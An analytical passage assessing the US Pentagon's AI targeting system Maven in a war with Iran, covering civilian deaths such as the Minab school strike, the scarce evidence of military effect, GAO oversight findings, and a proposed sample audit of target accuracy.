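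Dividing those deaths by the number of targets would tell readers little, because the deaths presumably include victims of Israeli strikes, while the 1,000 targets are American, and the two counts cover different periods. Responsibility for some strikes is also disputed. The UN mission held the United States responsible for missiles that killed 22 people at and around a sports hall in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike, but CENTCOM denies launching any strikes into that city. Independent counting is also slow. Airwars spent months identifying the dead from one school, and no group of that size could do the same for 1,000 targets a day.

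Evidence of military effect is even scarcer. CSIS reports the targets struck, but not what share were destroyed, how many missiles Iran could no longer fire, or how many aircraft the United States saved. Useful measures would include how many missiles Iran launched each day and how many ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which became a major battlefield. Even with those figures, it would be hard to separate Maven's contribution from that of the aircraft, the crews and the years of intelligence behind the target lists.

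In April 2025, before the war, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider plan for connecting sensors and commanders across the services, and had yet to set concrete goals and track progress towards them. Maven is now central to that plan. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme, and the Pentagon has since requested $2.3 billion for it and a companion system.

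The Pentagon could measure the quality of its target list with fairly little work by drawing 300 of the first day's targets at random and having analysts from outside CENTCOM establish what each building had actually been. If they found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1 percent, which could still mean up to ten wrong targets in 1,000. The sample would have only a 30 percent chance of including the Minab school, so the analysts should also examine every target that had a school, clinic or mosque within a few hundred metres.
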